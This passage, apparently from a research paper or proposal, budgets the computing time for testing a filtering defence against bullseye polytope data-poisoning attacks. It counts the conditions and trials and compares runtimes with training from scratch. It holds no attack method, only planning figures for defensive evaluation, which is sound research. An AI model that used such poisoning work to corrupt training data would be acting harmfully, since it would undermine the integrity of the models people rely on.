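The computing time is manageable for linear transfer. Testing four combinations of class sizes, each with no defence, random removal and four values of k, gives 24 conditions. With 60 targets in each, enough to put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 5% if no attack succeeds, the experiment needs 1,440 trials. Xu and colleagues report about 70 seconds for a bullseye polytope attack, so these trials would take a little over a day on one graphics processor. Training 1,440 networks from scratch would take about 78 days at the 78 minutes each that Yang and colleagues report, excluding the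 time to make the poisons or test the copying controls. Researchers could reduce this by first counting how many poisons the filter removes at each k, which requires no retraining, and then training networks only for the values where the count changes.
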